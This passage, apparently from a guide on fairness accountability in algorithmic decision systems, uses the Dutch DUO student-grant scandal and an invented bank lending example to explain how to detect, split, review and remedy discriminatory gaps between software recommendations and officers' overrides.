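Holstege and colleagues tested a tool that looks for unequal treatment without such data. It starts with all the students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the chosen measure, here the "high risk" label, varies most. It then tests on data it had set aside whether the most unusual cluster really differs from everyone else. Because checking many clusters makes a false alarm more likely, it applies a stricter statistical threshold.

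The tool picked out a cluster with more vocational students, more students living near their parents and more students aged 15–18 or 25–50. This was consistent with the statistics office's figures on migration background. But DUO's rule scored students on their education, age and distance from their parents, so the cluster largely reflected the rule's own criteria. Somebody still had to know, or find out, that students with a non-European background were more common in that cluster. An analyst at a bank could use the tool to decide where to look for an ethnic gap, but not to establish that one exists.

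### Deciding when to stop, and what to stop

The head of compliance needs a threshold agreed in advance, such as an approval rate for group B below 75% of group A's. With about 80 applicants from each group a month, chance alone could easily move the measured gap by 15 percentage points in either direction. Applying the threshold to a single month's figures would cause many false alarms, so the analyst should combine several months unless the change is very large.

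"Stop the tool" is also ambiguous. If the bank switches off only the correction, the gap it was meant to reduce widens again. If it switches off the whole scoring model, the officers have to decide unaided, so the bank needs enough of them. The Dutch education minister suspended DUO's algorithm in 2023, and DUO then chose home visits at random, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. Random selection was a good fallback for inspections because it gave every student the same chance of a visit. A bank can't hand out loans at random, so it has to prepare a different fallback in advance.

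### When the person responsible cannot intervene

An organisation can fill in every row of such a table and still have nobody able to act. *No One to Blame* uses the term "nominal responsibility" for cases in which someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. Suppose the bank appoints a "fairness lead" who signs a report every quarter. She needs the lending director's permission to change a cut-off, and only the software company can switch the tool off. If the gap grows, she will be formally responsible for it without the authority to correct it.

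The evidence for this category is thin. The study drew on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, but only three passages from the papers and three from the interviews support it. The researchers had collected the interviews for a broader project on accountability. This evidence shows that the problem is worth checking for, but not how common it is.

*No One to Blame* suggests asking whether the person who is formally responsible actually has the authority to intervene. That is a good start, but people may answer yes because the organisation chart gives them that authority. Some more specific warning signs are:

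- She needs permission from the person whose decisions she is supposed to check.
- She gets the results only after the bank has told applicants its decision.
- She would miss her own targets if she used her power.
- Nobody can describe how to stop the tool, or remember anyone trying.
- The duty belongs to someone who has left, or to a committee that meets four times a year.

A practice run would be more reliable than any of these. The bank could tell the fairness lead on an ordinary morning that group B's approvals have collapsed, and time how long she takes to stop the tool. She might discover that she has no password, or that the provider's support line doesn't open until the next day.

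The provider may not be able to stop it either. *No One to Blame* applied its questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found that it has no central off switch and that its licence gives users irrevocable rights. A bank that builds its correction from open-source code should therefore assume that only its own staff can turn it off. If the provider runs the software, the contract should give the bank the right to have it stopped immediately.

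If the bank finds that the fairness lead lacks the power to act, more training won't help. The bank should give her that power or make someone who already has it responsible instead.

### Records to keep

To find out later where a gap came from, the bank needs at least four facts about every application: the original recommendation, the corrected recommendation, the final decision and the reason for any override. A record might look like this:

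| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 585 |
| Original recommendation | Reject (cut-off 600) |
| Corrected recommendation | Approve (cut-off 570) |
| Final decision | Reject |
| Reason for override | Payslip shows $2,100 a month; applicant entered $3,400 |
| Officer, date and software version | Officer 14, 3 March, version 2.1 |

Many systems would keep only the corrected recommendation and the final decision. The bank could then count overrides but couldn't tell whether officers were rejecting the people the correction had helped. The record should also include how long the officer spent reading the file, since she could give a plausible reason without having read it.

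The bank should store applicants' group membership separately, so that the analyst can combine it with these records but the officer can't see it. European Union rules on sensitive data limit how long the bank may keep it.

### Splitting the gap by stage

Suppose the bank lowers group B's cut-off, as in the earlier example with 1,000 applicants in each group, and its officers then override some of the recommendations.

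| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recommendations | 62% | 35% | 27 points |
| Corrected recommendations | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| Final decisions | 62% | 41% | 21 points |

The correction removed 15 points of the gap, and the officers added back 9. A bank that measured only the final gap of 21 points might blame the software company for a weak correction. If it tested only the recommendations, it would think the gap was 12 points.

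| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended approvals that officers rejected | 20 of 620 (3%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Recommended rejections that officers approved | 20 of 380 (5%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |

The overrides cancelled out in group A but took away 90 loans overall in group B. Both kinds of override favoured group A, a pattern the bank would miss if it monitored only the total number.

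According to the original recommendations, 350 of the 500 recommended approvals in group B would have passed without the correction and 150 passed because of it. If 90 of the officers' 100 rejections were among those 150, the officers rejected 60% of the applicants whom the correction had helped and 3% of the others. That would look like resistance to the correction, but the applicants it helped also have the lowest scores among the recommended approvals. Before drawing that conclusion, the bank should check how often officers reject people in group A who are just above that group's cut-off.

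The Dutch audits separate the sources of a real disparity in much the same way. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), the algorithm labelled students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent. DUO's staff then selected them for home visits 6.2 times as often as other students. It isn't clear whether this figure includes the algorithm's effect. But even among students the algorithm had rated low-risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 1.8 times as often, and the risk label can't explain that difference. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* likewise concludes that the risk profile was biased and that manual selection made the bias worse, but it found no bias in the appeals procedure.

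### What the split does not prove

The 9-point difference between the recommendations and the decisions doesn't show that any officer was prejudiced. The statistics office made the same point about DUO's staff, since instructions such as leaving student residences out of home visits could also have produced the disparity. At the bank, a manager may have told officers to reject anyone with less than a year in their job, which might affect group B more.

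The officers may also have known something relevant. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, compared American lenders' decisions with recommendations from automated systems that didn't use race. The risk factors in their data explained most of the racial disparity in rejections, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. The automated recommendations showed that risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of that gap, so attributing all of it to prejudice would have overestimated the effect of prejudice.

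In the invented example, 400 of the 500 people whom the software recommends in group B would repay. The officers reject 100 of those 500 and approve 10 others, so the group's approval rate is 41% whichever applicants they choose. If everyone they rejected would have defaulted and everyone they added would repay, 82% of good borrowers in group B would get a loan, slightly more than the 80% under the corrected recommendations. If everyone they rejected would have repaid and everyone they added would default, only 60% of good borrowers would get a loan, and the officers would have completely undone the correction's benefit for them.

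A real bank can't tell which of these happened, because it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. DUO's results had a related problem. Algorithm Audit found that DUO detected more wrongly paid grants among students with a non-European background, mainly because it inspected them more. Using those results to justify the inspections would have been circular.

The 15 points also don't measure how much the bank gained by introducing the correction. Officers working with the old recommendations might have approved some of those 150 applicants anyway, so the bank still needs to compare final decisions from before and after the change.

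### Blind reviews and randomised checks

A blind second review can help show whether the officers had good reasons for rejecting recommended approvals. The bank takes the 120 recommended approvals that officers rejected, 100 in group B and 20 in group A, and mixes them with 120 that officers accepted, from the same groups and with similar scores. A second officer decides all 240 without seeing the recommendation or the first decision and, as far as possible, without knowing the applicant's group. If she approves the rejected files about as often as the accepted ones, the first officers probably had no good reason that appears in the file. If she rejects most of the files they rejected, they probably had good reasons.

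The review has limits. The second officer may share the first one's prejudices, and some clues to an applicant's group will remain. She also can't judge anything the first officer learned in a phone call and didn't write down.

A randomised check is more accurate. When an officer wants to reject an applicant recommended for approval, the bank grants the loan anyway in a random share of cases, excluding suspected fraud, and tracks repayment. It then compares these borrowers with those the officers accepted who had similar scores. If both groups repay equally often, the officers' overrides did not help the bank identify riskier borrowers.

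This costs money and time. With the earlier figures of $1,000 earned on a repaid loan and $4,000 lost on a default, the bank breaks even if 80% of borrowers repay. It would lose $200,000 on fifty such loans if every borrower defaulted, and defaulting would hurt the borrowers too. Fifty loans is also a small sample. If 40 were repaid, the true repayment rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The bank might therefore start with blind reviews and use randomised checks for small loans, or share the cost with other lenders.

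### After a complaint

Suppose an applicant in group B complains that the bank rejected her unfairly. Before anyone changes a setting, the bank should save the records and the software version it used. It should then compensate her or correct the decision, repair the system, and only then judge individual employees. In this order, she doesn't have to wait for help while the bank argues about who was at fault.

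A different officer, with the power to reverse the decision, reviews the file by a fixed date. If the rejection was wrong, the bank offers the applicant the loan on the original terms and covers any extra cost if she has had to borrow elsewhere. It then looks for others in the same position, starting with people in group B whom officers rejected against the software's recommendation. Most of them won't have complained, because they don't know what the software recommended.

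Journalists reported the pattern at DUO in June 2023, but the government did not announce a remedy, €61 million for more than 10,000 students, until November 2024. About two weeks before the announcement, a Dutch court had ruled that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid. That rule protects a student even if she can't show that a particular inspector was prejudiced. It presumably also helps some students who did break the rules, which is a real drawback of giving a remedy without examining every case.

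The bank can use the split by stage to decide where to start repairs. If most of the gap was already in the original recommendations, it should look at the model and its data. If the correction did less than expected, it should retest the cut-offs. If overrides restored the gap, it should look at the officers' instructions, workload and grounds for overriding before it buys new software. It should also consider whether to use the system at all. A Dutch state commission has recommended that public bodies stop using data-driven profiling altogether, and named DUO, according to Cursor's *State Commission*.

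**Judgement of individuals.** The bank can now assess each person's conduct. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposal for investigating accidents caused by groups of AI agents, borrows four questions from negligence law that work here too: did the person have a duty, did they breach it, did the breach make a difference, and what harm followed? An officer who gave no reason for an override breached her duty. But if the blind reviewer also rejected the applicant because of a false payslip, the missing reason probably didn't change the result. The bank should still correct the officer's conduct, but it shouldn't blame her for an unfair rejection.

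The bank should also check how the overrides were spread among officers. If ten officers each rejected about ten of the 100 applicants, the cause is more likely a shared instruction or habit. If one officer rejected 60 of them, she has more to explain, provided she received a similar mix of files. If there are signs that an officer discriminated deliberately, the bank should immediately take that officer off new applications as a precaution.

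The same questions apply to people who never open a file. If the analyst reported the growing gap in March and the head of compliance did nothing until June, the head of compliance has to explain the delay. If the analyst never received the override data, the bank has to find out who decided not to send it.
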